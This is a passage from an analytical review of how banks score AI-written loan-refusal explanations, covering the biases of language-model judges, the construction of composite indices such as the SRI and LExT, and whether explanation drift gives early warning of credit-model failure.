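Explanations did not mislead two of the judges, which rejected wrong answers more often when shown them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate for wrong answers rose from 61.5% to between 63.5% and 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to between 34.4% and 39.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's criterion shifted by about the same amount for filler as for plausible explanations, so the explanations' content seems to have had little effect on its judgments. Luna did not show the same resistance on a second dataset, about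 objects in everyday scenes, where plain justifications lowered its rejection of wrong answers from 75.0% to 70.8% and of right answers from 14.2% to 7.5%.

The judges ran at the lowest reasoning setting their providers offered. This may have helped Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose lowest setting was "low", while the other proprietary models used "minimal" or no reasoning. But six open models were still swayed when Cai and colleagues had them reason before giving a verdict. The study included no Anthropic models and none of the GPT-6 models that Arunkumar tested, so newer judges may do better.

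Changing the prompt helped only a little. Persuasive explanations had reduced the rate at which ten judges rejected wrong answers from 40.2% to 24.4%. Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers raised this rate to 30.4%, and having them work out their own answer first raised it to 27.5%. Warning them that the explanation might bias or persuade them had almost no effect, and the same was true of asking them to summarise it.

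The conservative instruction also raised the share of right answers rejected, from 11.3% to 14.3%, so it mostly shifted the cut-off back towards rejection. Its effect depended heavily on the judge. The share of wrong answers rejected rose from 25.8% to 48.5% for Gemma 3 12B but fell from 12.5% to 11.5% for InternVL3.5 8B.

### From answers to explanations

This experiment tested verdicts on answers, whereas the SRI's judge scores explanations. Applying the result to the SRI takes an argument:

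1. A convincing text makes judges more willing to accept a claim that the evidence contradicts.
2. "We refused your loan mainly because of your income" is a claim about the credit model, and the attributions are the evidence.
3. A convincing letter should therefore make a judge more willing to accept a false account of the model.
4. If so, a score for faithfulness partly measures plausibility.

The third step is an inference that could fail for two reasons. First, the explanation was secondary in the experiment, but a judge that scores explanations has to examine it. Second, a short list of attributions is much easier to check than an X-ray, and the effect was smaller on easy questions.

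In a variation closer to scoring explanations, Cai and colleagues told five judges to assess the answer's correctness, its fit with the image and the quality of the explanation together. Plain justifications still lowered the rejection of wrong answers by 8.3 points, compared with 12.8 under the normal instructions, but the judges were still giving a verdict on the answer. Brassard found that GPT-4 often missed false statements edited into explanations, which also suggests that explanations can mislead a judge, but did not vary how convincing the explanations were.

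No published study appears to test the third step directly. A bank could test it by taking refused applications with known attributions and writing four letters for each. Two letters would cite the true main reason and two would cite a false one, with one convincing and one clumsy letter in each pair. The judge would receive the attributions and decide whether each letter was faithful. The inference would hold if the judge accepted convincing letters more often than clumsy ones, both when the cited reason was true and when it was false.

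### Whether a judge notices what changed

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested judges on text using a two-part definition of construct validity, where the construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure. The verdict must stay the same when an edit leaves the construct alone, and change when an edit changes the construct. A judge that gives every letter a 4 meets the first condition but fails the second, much like the constant explainer that scored 1 for stability.

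Seven judges rated whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Some edits made a claim broader, for example by changing "in this basin" to "in all basins". Others made it stronger, for example by changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". Control edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Three people checked which edits changed what was claimed, so the test did not depend on another model's output.

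Chen and colleagues set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the control edits. The judges then kept their verdicts on an average of 94.5% of those edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout only 9.3%. The judges detected 38.3% of the edits that made a claim broader, 26.2% of those that made it stronger, and 21.0% of those that removed a hedge such as "may".

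Most of these judges were small or inexpensive models, and looser cut-offs would have caught more changes but raised more false alarms. The result still matters for consistency scores. If one letter reads "your income may have contributed slightly" and the next reads "your income was decisive", the explanation has changed a great deal, but a judge that missed the difference would score the pair as consistent. The bank therefore has to test its judge with real changes as well as harmless ones.

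### Whether a judge's stated reason drives its score

Many prompts ask the judge for a sentence of reasoning, which would be a good check on the judge if it described what produced the score. Chehbouni and colleagues point out that studies of judges' explanations have examined whether the explanations are coherent or stable, but not whether they are faithful.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) looked for signs of rationalisation, which means giving a respectable reason for a choice that had another cause. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries. In most tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they differed little in quality. The researchers then labelled one summary as a language model's and the other as an older program's, swapped the labels, or attached a meaningless badge.

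With a plain prompt, the judges were easily swayed. They first decided under swapped labels, and when the researchers then revealed the other labelling, they changed their verdict in 76% to 85% of cases. Padding a summary with redundant text raised the share of verdicts in its favour by 4 to 11 percentage points. In 30% to 55% of cases, the judge's explanation included language that fitted the padding, such as praise for detail.

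The explanations also changed when the verdict didn't, but the published size of this change, between 0.75 and 0.81, is hard to believe, because 0.5 on that scale would already mean that two texts had nothing in common. The plain-prompt judges moved towards the verdict that the "true" labels favoured but hardly at all towards the one that the swapped labels favoured, which doesn't fit the idea that judges simply follow labels.

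Tapwal and colleagues reduced these effects by making the judge first write notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations, and then score the summaries from those notes alone. The share of verdicts that changed after the reveal fell to between 5% and 22%, and padding moved at most two points. Part of the improvement came from ties, because these judges called 82% to 94% of the matched pairs equal, which the plain-prompt judges almost never did.

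Padding was more effective, moving 9 to 14 points, when the four criteria were listed without fixing the evidence first. A rubric alone may just give a judge more acceptable reasons for its verdict. The models were small and the paper gives no margins of error, so a bank should repeat the test with its own judge.

It could also test the link between reason and score more directly by editing the notes before the judge scores the letter. If a note says the letter leaves out the applicant's debt, and deleting the note doesn't change the score, the omission probably didn't lower it.

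### Length

Early studies found that judges favour long answers. Recent results disagree about how much:

- *Reliability without Validity* measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, but warns against generalising from one rubric and one way of measuring.
- *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* added a stock piece of padding to answers. The bias was 0.547 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for the strongest judges.
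- *Judging the Judges* found that three judges preferred padded answers, by 0.24 to 0.44. GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude slightly preferred the shorter version.
- *BabelJudge* found that one judge's susceptibility to padding rose from 0.075 in English to 0.250 in Hindi.

These studies define the bias differently, so their figures aren't comparable, but the differences within each study are informative. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) suggests that a stronger judge helps, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) suggests that even the direction of the bias depends on the model. Given the result from *BabelJudge* (2026), a bank that serves customers in several languages should test its judge in each of them. Very low figures like those in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) are encouraging but don't replace a test on the bank's own letters. A simple test would be to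 pad 50 letters with repetition and score both versions.

A judge can be right to prefer the longer text. A letter that gives all the reasons for a refusal should score higher than one that stops after the first. When *Judging the Judges* compared complete answers with truncated ones, every model chose the complete version at least 88% of the time.

A judge's agreement with people can conceal a length bias, because people's choices may also depend on length. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs that saw only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. These programs matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, where guessing would match 50%. RewardBench, another test set, was designed to stop judges from gaining by preferring long answers. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7% of its pairs, which gives an advantage to a judge that favors short answers.

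### Models from the same family

Chehbouni and colleagues cite several studies in which judges gave inflated scores to text from their own model family. The bias can also arise indirectly, which researchers call preference leakage. If a bank trains its letter-writing model on examples generated by one provider's model and uses a related model as the judge, the judge may favour the letters because they resemble its own output.

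Most of that evidence is from 2025 or earlier and concerns answers, but the rates that Cai and colleagues published give a more recent hint about explanations. They had Gemini 3 Flash write a second set of plain justifications for the same answers. The three Gemini judges rejected 45.4% of wrong answers on average when GPT-5.4 mini had written the justification, and 39.4% when Gemini 3 Flash had. For the other 11 judges, the rate rose from 25.4% with GPT-5.4 mini's justifications to 27.4% with Gemini 3 Flash's.

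This could be chance, because six points is only about six answers per judge and the three GPT judges showed little sign of favouring GPT's justifications. Still, a bank can easily avoid the risk by using a judge from a different family than the model that writes its letters.

### Correcting scores with a labelled sample

Defenders of language-model judges can reply that every measuring instrument has errors, and that a bank can correct for errors whose size it knows. It would label a sample of letters as good or bad, run the judge on them, and record the share of good letters it accepts (t) and the share of bad letters it accepts (f). If the judge then accepts a share a of a new batch, the share of good letters in the batch, p, follows from a = pt + (1 − p)f:

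$$p=\frac{a-f}{t-f}$$

In the image experiment, judges shown plain justifications accepted on average 87.4% of right answers and 70.3% of wrong ones. If a judge with these rates accepts 80% of a batch, the corrected estimate of the share that is right is (0.800 − 0.703)/(0.874 − 0.703), or about 57%.

The correction works much better for a good judge than for a poor one. With 100 bad letters in the labelled sample, the bank would know the judge's 70.3% acceptance rate for bad letters only to within about nine points either way. That uncertainty alone would allow p to be anywhere from 9% to 72%. For a judge that accepts 95% of good letters and 10% of bad ones, the range would be 81% to 84%.

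The labelled sample also has to resemble the letters that the bank will score. If the bank had measured its judge on answers without explanations, where the acceptance rates were 76.7% and 57.6%, the formula would have given an estimate that 117% of the batch was right. Chen and colleagues similarly point out that the guarantees of a correction method by Feng and colleagues depend on the soundness of the labelled sample. The sample also goes out of date if a developer tunes the letter-writing system to get more letters past the judge, because the judge will then accept more bad letters than it did in the bank's test.

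The correction gives the share of good letters in a batch but doesn't identify the bad ones. Faithfulness labels would have to come from the attributions or from new runs of the credit model, because people can't judge faithfulness just by reading a letter.

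## Combining scores into one index

When a bank scores its explanations for stability, plausibility and faithfulness, someone will want to combine the scores into a single number, called a composite index. Statisticians have long built such indices to rank countries, so the usual mistakes are well known. The standard guide is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

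### Choices that come before the average

The handbook sets out ten steps. These matter most for an index of explanations:

1. Define what the index measures and choose components to match.
2. Deal with missing values.
3. Check how closely the components are related.
4. Put the components on one scale.
5. Weight and combine them.
6. Test how much the result depends on the earlier choices.
7. Break the index back into its components to find out what is driving it.

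The handbook warns at the first step that "what is badly defined is likely to be badly measured". The SRI is badly defined because Baviskar's two papers use the name for different qualities.

A score is missing when the judge returns something the software can't read as a number. Dropping the pairs with missing scores does little harm if the failures are random. But if the judge fails mostly on garbled explanations, dropping those pairs raises the index, because the worst explanations no longer count. No statistical test can rule this out, according to the handbook, so the bank should have someone read a sample of the failures.

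Combining closely related components can lead to double counting. The SRI's cosine similarity and rank correlation both compare the same two lists of attributions, so the attributions get two thirds of the weight. The OECD doesn't recommend automatically cutting the weight of related components. In its example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but they may still measure different things. For the SRI, a reasonable compromise would be to average the two numerical measures, then average the result with the judge's score.

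Putting components on one scale can unintentionally change their weights. If the bank rescales the cosine and the rank correlation from the range −1 to 1 to the range 0 to 1, a fall of 0.10 in the original cosine becomes a fall of 0.05. The judge's scale stays the same, so a change in the judge's score counts twice as much as an equal change in the original cosine or rank correlation.

Equal weights are also a choice, and the OECD notes that they can disguise a lack of evidence for any particular weighting. The running example in its handbook is the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, which combines eight measures such as patents and internet access. Finland came first of 23 countries under all five of the handbook's weighting methods, but South Korea ranked from second to sixth. A bank can trust a result like Finland's much more than one like South Korea's, but it has to try several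 weightings to tell them apart.

### What each rule does with one bad score

Suppose the attributions barely move when an applicant's details change slightly, but the letter-writing model now says that debt lowered the risk instead of raising it. The cosine and the rank correlation might both be 0.95, and the judge, reading the two letters, might give them 0.20 for consistency. The index then depends on how the bank combines the scores:

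| Rule | Calculation | Index | Response under the SRI's alarm levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the scores and divide by three | 0.70 | Enhanced monitoring |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the scores and take the cube root | 0.57 | Manual review |
| Harmonic mean | Divide three by the sum of 1/score | 0.42 | Quarantine |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.20 | Quarantine |

The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, meaning two high scores can make up for a low one. The minimum allows none, and the other two rules are in between.

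In an example from the OECD, one country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures, and another scores 6 on all four. Both have an arithmetic mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. Raising one of the first country's 1s to 2 would add about 0.4 to its geometric mean, while raising one of the second country's 6s to 7 would add about 0.2. The geometric mean therefore gives a country more reason to work on its weakest areas.

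The Human Development Index is a precedent for changing the rule. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses it to combine life expectancy, education and income per person, after scaling each to run from 0 to 1. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the formulas from before and after 2010:

$$H_{\text{old}}=\tfrac{1}{3}(I_L+I_S+I_Y),\qquad H_{\text{new}}=(I_L\,I_S\,I_Y)^{1/3}$$

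The three terms are the scaled scores for life expectancy, schooling and income. UNDP changed several parts of the index that year, but according to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the change to a geometric mean most affected the trade-offs between the three. UNDP's *Technical Notes* (2025) still use the geometric mean.

According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2019), one reason for the change is that a high score in one area no longer fully makes up for a low score in another. Another reason is that a 1% fall in any of the three scores now has the same effect on the index. A geometric mean would work the same way for explanation scores. If the judge's score in the example halved from 0.20 to 0.10, the arithmetic mean would fall only from 0.70 to 0.67, but the geometric mean would fall by 21%, from 0.57 to 0.45.

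Economists debated the new rule on the website of New York University's Development Research Institute. One contributor wrote in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa* (2010) that critics should judge the method by its principles, not by whether they liked its conclusions. Another agreed in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010) that the old rule was dubious, but showed that the new one substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa, even with the same data. A bank that changed its rule would likewise see its weakest explanations score lower, even if the explanations themselves were the same. It would have to recalculate its past values and reset its alarm levels.

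The geometric mean also has trade-offs, which critics of the Human Development Index have called troubling. In the loan example, a rise in the judge's score from 0.20 to 0.21 would make up for a fall in the cosine from 0.95 to 0.90. This is a poor trade-off because the cosine is an exact calculation and the judge's score is a noisy estimate. If the judge's score could be off by 0.05 either way, the arithmetic mean would lie between 0.68 and 0.72, and the geometric mean between 0.51 and 0.61.

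Negative scores are another problem. If the cosine and the rank correlation are both −0.9 and the judge's score is 0.8, the minus signs cancel and the geometric mean is 0.87. An almost completely reversed explanation would look stable, so the bank has to rescale the components before multiplying them.

Taking the minimum prevents a high score from making up for a low one, but it is oversensitive to noise. Suppose the true value of all three components is 0.80, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The lowest of the three would be below 0.75 about 67% of the time, compared with about 19% for their arithmetic mean. A bank that used the minimum with Baviskar's alarm levels would spend much of its time investigating false alarms.

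### How far the judge can move the SRI

In Baviskar's calm market, the cosine was 0.92 and the rank correlation 0.89. With those two fixed, the judge's score would have to fall below these values to set off each alarm:

| Alarm | SRI formula | Geometric mean | Half the weight on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring (index below 0.75) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Manual review (below 0.65) | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
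| Quarantine (below 0.50) | Impossible | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Under the SRI formula, even a score of 0 from the judge leaves the index at 0.60, so the judge alone can never trigger quarantine, however badly the meaning of the explanations has changed.

This may be prudent, because a language model's opinion is weak grounds for shutting down a credit model. But when the judge detects a change in meaning that the other two scores don't capture, their high values mask its low score in the combined index.

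In the stressed market, the judge has the opposite effect. The cosine and the rank correlation are already low there, so any score below 0.58 from the judge triggers manual review. A prompt change that lowered the published score of 0.67 by 0.10 would be enough, and that is less than half a point on a five-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the judge had given the same 0.88 as in the calm market, the index would have been exactly 0.75 and no alarm would have gone off.

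Baviskar acknowledges that the judge's score depends on a prompt, which adds assumptions and possible biases, but publishes results for only one prompt. Scoring 2,000 loans doesn't protect against this dependence, because a new prompt can shift all the scores in the same direction.

The handbook's answer is to vary all the doubtful choices together. Take the stressed-market components, and vary the judge's score by 0.10 either way, the scale of the other two components, and the rule for combining them:

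| Rule and scale | Judge 0.57 | Judge 0.67 | Judge 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, original | 0.647 (review) | 0.680 (monitoring) | 0.713 (monitoring) |
| Arithmetic, rescaled | 0.752 (no alarm) | 0.785 (no alarm) | 0.818 (no alarm) |
| Geometric, original | 0.643 (review) | 0.679 (monitoring) | 0.711 (monitoring) |
| Geometric, rescaled | 0.739 (monitoring) | 0.780 (no alarm) | 0.817 (no alarm) |
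| Minimum, original | 0.570 (review) | 0.640 (review) | 0.640 (review) |
| Minimum, rescaled | 0.570 (review) | 0.670 (monitoring) | 0.770 (no alarm) |

Six of the 18 combinations lead to manual review, six to monitoring and six to no alarm. The same variations on the calm-market components never set off an alarm, and the calm index is always higher than the stressed one. So the finding that explanations changed more in the stressed market does not depend on these choices, although retraining the models could still overturn it. But the action the bank should take depends almost entirely on choices that Baviskar does not justify.

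Averaging over loans also lets high scores compensate for low ones. A mean SRI of 0.90 could come from 2,000 loans that all scored 0.90, or from 1,750 that scored 1.00 and 250 that scored 0.20. In the second case, one applicant in eight would have an explanation that was not robust to a small change. The bank could detect this by reporting the share of loans below each alarm level along with the mean.

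### LExT: plausibility and faithfulness in one score

In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) proposed the Language Explanation Trustworthiness score (LExT), an index for the two qualities that the SRI formula leaves out. They tested it on six small language models that answered medical questions and explained their answers. Three of the models had extra medical training. The questions came from QPain, a set of cases about pain treatment, and PubMedQA, which is based on research abstracts.

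| Part of the index | Component | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Correctness | Similarity to an expert's explanation, adjusted for shared medical terms |
| Plausibility | Consistency | How little that similarity varies over repeated runs and reworded prompts |
| Faithfulness | Question answering | Share of questions, written from the explanation, that the model says the explanation answers |
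| Faithfulness | Counterfactual stability | Whether the model reverses its answer when given an explanation rewritten to support the opposite |
| Faithfulness | Contextual faithfulness | How often the model admits it can't answer once the words it called important are gone |

Plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F) are each an average of their components. The index starts with the average of P and F and subtracts a penalty for the gap between them:

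$$T=\frac{P+F}{2}-\frac{(P-F)^2}{2(P+F)}$$

This is simpler than it looks. Putting both terms over the same denominator gives

$$T=\frac{(P+F)^2-(P-F)^2}{2(P+F)}=\frac{4PF}{2(P+F)}=\frac{2PF}{P+F}$$

because the squared terms cancel and leave 4PF. The result is the harmonic mean, the same rule that turns precision and recall into an F1 score. Shailya and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to get it.

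On QPain, the medical model Biomistral scored 0.766 for plausibility and 0.236 for faithfulness. The plain average of these scores is 0.50, but LExT, which uses their harmonic mean, is 0.361. Raising Biomistral's plausibility to 1 would increase LExT only to 0.38, while an equal gain in faithfulness would increase it to 0.58. This partly addresses the worry that a bank could raise its index by making false letters sound better, since greater plausibility raises the harmonic mean only slightly when faithfulness is low.

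But the rule gives plausibility and faithfulness equal weight. A letter that truthfully cites a postcode as the reason might score 0.20 for plausibility and 0.90 for faithfulness, while a plausible letter that gives a false reason might score 0.90 and 0.20, and both would get 0.33. Shailya and colleagues meant to penalise both kinds of gap equally, but a lender is legally required to give the real reason and has no duty to make it sound sensible.

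The consistency component has a more basic fault, because it can't fall below 0.75. It is 1 minus the variance of the similarities to the expert's explanation. The variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 0.25 (if it is calculated by dividing by the number of values), which happens when half of them are 0 and half are 1. The published consistency values ran only from 0.964 to 0.999.

A component's stated weight in an index can be very different from its influence on the rankings. Consistency makes up half of plausibility, but it barely affects the rankings because it adds about 0.5 to every model's score. The differences in plausibility come almost entirely from correctness, which ranged from 0.269 to 0.589.

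In one of the paper's examples, a model gave a coherent explanation on the first run, with a similarity of 0.87, and nonsense on the fifth, with a similarity of 0.32. If the three runs in between were as good as the first, the consistency score would still be 0.95. Using the standard deviation instead of the variance would lower it to 0.78, which better reflects one failure in five.

Comparing explanations with a reference can hide differences between them, even with a better measure of spread. Suppose an expert cites debt as the reason for refusing a loan, and over five runs the model cites income, loan amount, employment, age and postcode. If each explanation is equally far from the expert's, the variance is zero and consistency is a perfect 1. To measure stability, Shailya and colleagues would have to compare the five explanations with one another.

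The scale of the similarities is also misleading. An empty explanation had a similarity of 0.31 to the expert's, and "If you were a chatbot, how would you respond?" scored 0.46. To correct for this, Shailya and colleagues multiplied the similarity by the share of the explanation's medical terms that the expert also used, raised to the power 0.2. The penalty is mild unless no terms match. An explanation with one matching term in ten keeps 63% of its similarity, while one with none gets 0. The correction applies to correctness but not to consistency, so a model that returned an empty explanation every time would get a perfect consistency score.

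The faithfulness components can also reward bad behaviour. Meditron, another medical model, scored fairly well on contextual faithfulness for QPain (0.589) because it tended to answer "Unknown" by default. A model that followed any rewritten explanation it was given would get full marks for counterfactual stability, even if its original explanation was not the real reason for its answer.

The published faithfulness scores don't match the described method. In 11 of the 12 results, they equal the average of counterfactual stability and contextual faithfulness, leaving out the question-answering score. Including it would swap second and third place on PubMedQA. Llama 3, a general-purpose model, would fall from 0.53 to 0.52, while MMed-Llama3, its medically trained relative, would rise from 0.52 to 0.55. Shailya and colleagues highlight the finding that general-purpose models beat medical ones,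 but for these two models on PubMedQA, that finding depends on leaving out the question-answering score.

### One number or several

The reasons for combining scores into one number are mostly practical. A bank choosing between two letter-writing systems has to rank them, an alarm has to either go off or not, and a board will find one figure easier to read than six. The OECD lists similar advantages for comparing countries. If the bank publishes only separate scores, each manager will weigh them privately. An index with stated weights at least lets others criticize the weighting.

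Combining the scores into one number can hide a serious fault. An SRI of 0.70 could mean that all three components were 0.70, or that two were 0.95 and the judge's score was 0.20. The bank might need a more stable credit model in the first case and a better letter-writing model in the second. UNDP likewise says that the Human Development Index alone cannot measure human development.

A test of a different skill shows how a separate score can mislead when nobody reads it alongside the others. Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, gave 12 language models scrambled four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The models had to restore the order and explain the meaning. Averaged over the models, structural consistency, which measures how little the quality of the explanation depends on the scrambling, was highest in Korean:

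| Script | Consistency | Correctly restored |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 0.64 | 25.2% |
| Traditional Chinese | 0.62 | 20.3% |
| Japanese | 0.59 | 19.7% |
| Korean | 0.76 | 5.7% |

The models were consistent in Korean largely because they failed regardless of the order. Averaging consistency with accuracy would have raised their scores for failing consistently. Kang and colleagues argue for reporting separate scores, with the share of expressions restored as the main result.

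The researchers also tested whether their rankings depended on the choice of components, weights and combination rule. Rankings from altered versions of the index had a Spearman correlation of 0.842 to 0.931 with the original. They call this stable, but with 12 models, a correlation of 0.842 means that a typical model moved about two places. The rankings are stable enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but not to order neighbours in the table reliably.

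Whether an average makes sense depends on what its components measure. Averaging three noisy measurements of the same quality cancels some of the noise and loses little information. But if the scores measure different qualities, such as plausibility and faithfulness, a high score on one doesn't indicate whether the other is acceptable. The SRI is a mix of these two cases, because all its components measure change but only the judge's score takes meaning into account.

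The bank doesn't need an average to set alarms. It could set a separate alarm for each component, but this would produce more false alarms. If three independent alarms each go off wrongly in 5% of months, there will be at least one false alarm in about 14% of months. The bank can compensate by setting each alarm's level lower.

It is probably best to use the index for rankings and trends, and to set separate minimum scores for the components so that a low score on any of them is noticed. The bank has to calculate the components anyway, so publishing them takes almost no extra work.

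### A specification for a sounder index

The specification below combines remedies for the faults described above. It is not a published method, and no study has tested it. It measures how much a bank's explanations change when an application changes slightly and the predicted risk stays about the same. Cases where the predicted risk changes need a separate report, because a different explanation may be correct for them.

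**Rescaled components, with the noise floor subtracted.** For each component, the bank measures three average similarities: between explanations before and after a small change (c), between two runs on the same application (f), and between explanations for different applicants who received the same decision (b). The rescaled score is

$$s=\frac{c-b}{f-b}$$

A score of 1 means the small change made no more difference than running the system again. A score of 0 means it made as much difference as switching to another applicant. The loss, 1 − s, equals (f − c)/(f − b), so it counts only the change beyond the noise floor, which is the change a second run produces.

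Suppose a lenient judge gives 0.90 to explanations from two runs on the same application, 0.70 to explanations for different applicants, and 0.80 to explanations before and after a small change. The rescaled score s for the small change is 0.50, because 0.80 is halfway between 0.70 and 0.90. The bank should calculate s from averages over a few hundred applications, because the ratio for a single loan would be erratic.

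If a system gives everyone the same explanation, f and b are both 1 and the formula usefully gives 0/0 instead of a score. As a non-triviality check, the bank should publish an index only if f is clearly higher than b. Because explanations can differ between applicants and still be false, the bank should also check them against the attributions or test whether they help someone predict the credit model's decisions on new applications.

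The two numerical measures share half the weight, and the judge's score has the other half. A bank whose judge is unreliable should give it less weight and publish the reason. The arithmetic mean is safer here than the geometric mean, which exaggerates noise when rescaled scores are close to 0. Setting a minimum for each component then prevents a high score on one from hiding a low score on another.

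**Uncertainty intervals.** The bank recalculates the index with different samples of loans, retrained versions of the credit model, repeated runs of the judge and several wordings of its prompt. It then reports the range that contains 95% of the results. If the judge's rescaled score varies across wordings with a standard deviation of 0.10, that alone makes the index uncertain by about 0.10 either way. Averaging over four wordings would halve that uncertainty. With 200 applications and three comparisons for each, using four wordings takes 2,400 calls to the judge.

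To set the first alarm level, the bank calculates the index for past months in which the credit model performed normally and picks the level that only 5% of those months fell below. This gives about one false alarm every 20 months. Estimating the level well takes several years of monthly values, and the bank has to recalculate it whenever the judge, the prompt or the explanation method changes. The level controls false alarms but doesn't show how many real faults the index would catch. The bank could test that by introducing faults deliberately, for example by training a copy of the credit model on scrambled data, and checking whether the alarm goes off.

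## Whether explanation change gives early warning of model failure

Baviskar's case for the SRI is mainly about timing. AUROC and accuracy can be calculated only once the bank knows which loans defaulted, which may take years. According to both papers, an attack changes a model's explanations before it does much damage to its predictions, so a bank that watched the index could step in early. The argument has three premises:

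1. Explanations change under weaker attacks, or earlier in time, than performance does.
2. The evidence compares the two changes on a fair scale.
3. Some alarm level catches most failures without raising many false alarms.

### Falling further is not falling first

In the stress paper, Baviskar compares a 24.4% fall in the index with an 8.77% fall in AUROC and calls the ratio consistent with early warning. But the index figure compares attacked loans from the calm market with attacked loans from the stressed market, while the AUROC figure compares the stressed loans before and after the attack.

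A fairer comparison measures every change from before the attack to after it. An unattacked explanation compared with itself should score 1 on all three components, so the index starts at 1:

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| SRI | 1.00 to 0.90 (−10%) | 1.00 to 0.68 (−32%) |
| AUROC | 1.0000 to 0.9554 (−4.5%) | 1.0000 to 0.9123 (−8.8%) |
| Accuracy | 0.9985 to 0.5940 (−40.5%) | 0.9970 to 0.6155 (−38.3%) |
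| Expected loss per loan | $157 to $491 (+213%) | $162 to $482 (+198%) |

The index still falls further than AUROC, but part of that gap comes from the scale, because random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 rather than 0. Measured from 0.5, AUROC fell by 8.9% for the calm model and 17.5% for the stress model. In the calm market, the 8.9% fall is almost the same as the index's 10% fall.

Accuracy fell further than the index in both markets. The attacked models were less accurate than predicting that every borrower would repay, which would have been right for 82.6% of loans in the calm market and 81.8% in the stressed one.

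Even a fair ratio would not show whether the index or AUROC fell first, because Baviskar measured the index at only one attack strength. If the index fell three points for every point AUROC lost as the attack grew stronger, both would start falling at the same time. The index would be more sensitive, but that would help only if it were not also noisier.

### Why accuracy collapsed while AUROC held up

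An attack can sharply reduce accuracy without changing AUROC, which depends only on the order of the risk scores. Suppose two borrowers who will repay have predicted risks of 10% and 20%, two who will default have 90% and 95%, and the bank refuses anyone above 50%. An attack raises the first two scores to 60% and 70% and lowers the others to 80% and 85%. Both defaulters still rank above both repayers, so AUROC stays at 1, but accuracy drops from 100% to 50% because the bank now refuses everyone.

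Something similar happened to Baviskar's models. At the cut-off that the paper calls balanced, the calm model missed 0.9% of defaults before the attack. That is three loans out of 348, which accounts for all its errors, so it had not wrongly flagged a single good loan. After the attack it flagged 49.9% of them. The stress model went from none to 44.3%. (The paper describes this cut-off as the median risk score, but a median cut-off would have flagged half of all loans from the start. The error counts fit a cut-off at a predicted risk of 50%.)

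Baviskar could reply that applicants would tamper with an application only to look less risky, so the damage that matters is missed defaults. These rose only from 0.9% to 2.3% in the calm market and from 1.6% to 5.8% in the stressed one, so by this measure the explanations did change more than the decisions. This is the best support in either paper for the early-warning claim. But most of the loans behind the published index were presumably good ones, so its fall may mostly reflect loans whose predictions had already gone badly wrong. To make this argument, Baviskar would have to calculate the index for the defaulters alone.

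Baviskar calculates expected loss by multiplying each loan's predicted chance of default by the amount at risk and the share of it the bank would lose. The figure tripled because the model's risk estimates rose, not because more borrowers defaulted. Baviskar attributes the rise to missed defaults, but a missed default is a loan with a low predicted risk, which would lower the figure. The extra $334 per loan in the calm market therefore measures how wrong the estimates became, not money lost.

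In the calm market, the model tripled its risk estimates and flagged half its good customers, which a bank would still want to know about. The index stood at 0.90, far above the first alarm level of 0.75, so the failure was missed. In the stressed market the monitoring alarm did go off, but at an attack strength that had already ruined the model's accuracy. The published results therefore do not show that the alarm gives early warning.

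### Attack strength and time

The robustness paper comes closer to a proper test, because Baviskar varies the strength of the attack:

| Limit on the change to each feature | AUROC | SRI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.735 | Not published |
| 0.01 | About 0.712 | Not published |
| 0.05 | 0.658 | Not published |
| 0.10 | About 0.56 | Not published |

The paper labels these AUROC figures "illustrative", and without the missing column nobody can check whether the index fell first. At the weakest attack, AUROC had already lost about a tenth of its margin over random guessing. The index may or may not have fallen below an alarm level by then.

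Attack strength is also a poor proxy for time, because an attacker need not start with a weak attack and strengthen it gradually. In everyday use, the bank receives only the altered application and has no original to compare it with, so it can calculate the SRI only by attacking its own model as a test. That test measures how fragile the model is, not whether anyone is tampering with applications. Baviskar leaves for future work the question of whether explanation drift consistently comes before failure in real deployments.

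### Explanation shift

A bank without the original applications can compare groups instead, such as last year's applicants and this month's. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed a way to do this without data on who defaulted. They calculate SHAP values for data like the training data and for new data, then train a classifier to tell which set each explanation came from. If the classifier's AUROC is close to 0.5, the bank's model is using its inputs much as before, while a clearly higher AUROC means the explanations have shifted.

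One experiment compared 50,000 cases in which two inputs were unrelated with 50,000 in which they had a correlation of 0.2. Each input's distribution stayed the same, so tests on single inputs found no significant change (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60). The same test on the SHAP values detected the change with near certainty. In lending, a similar change would be high debt and low income starting to occur together more often.

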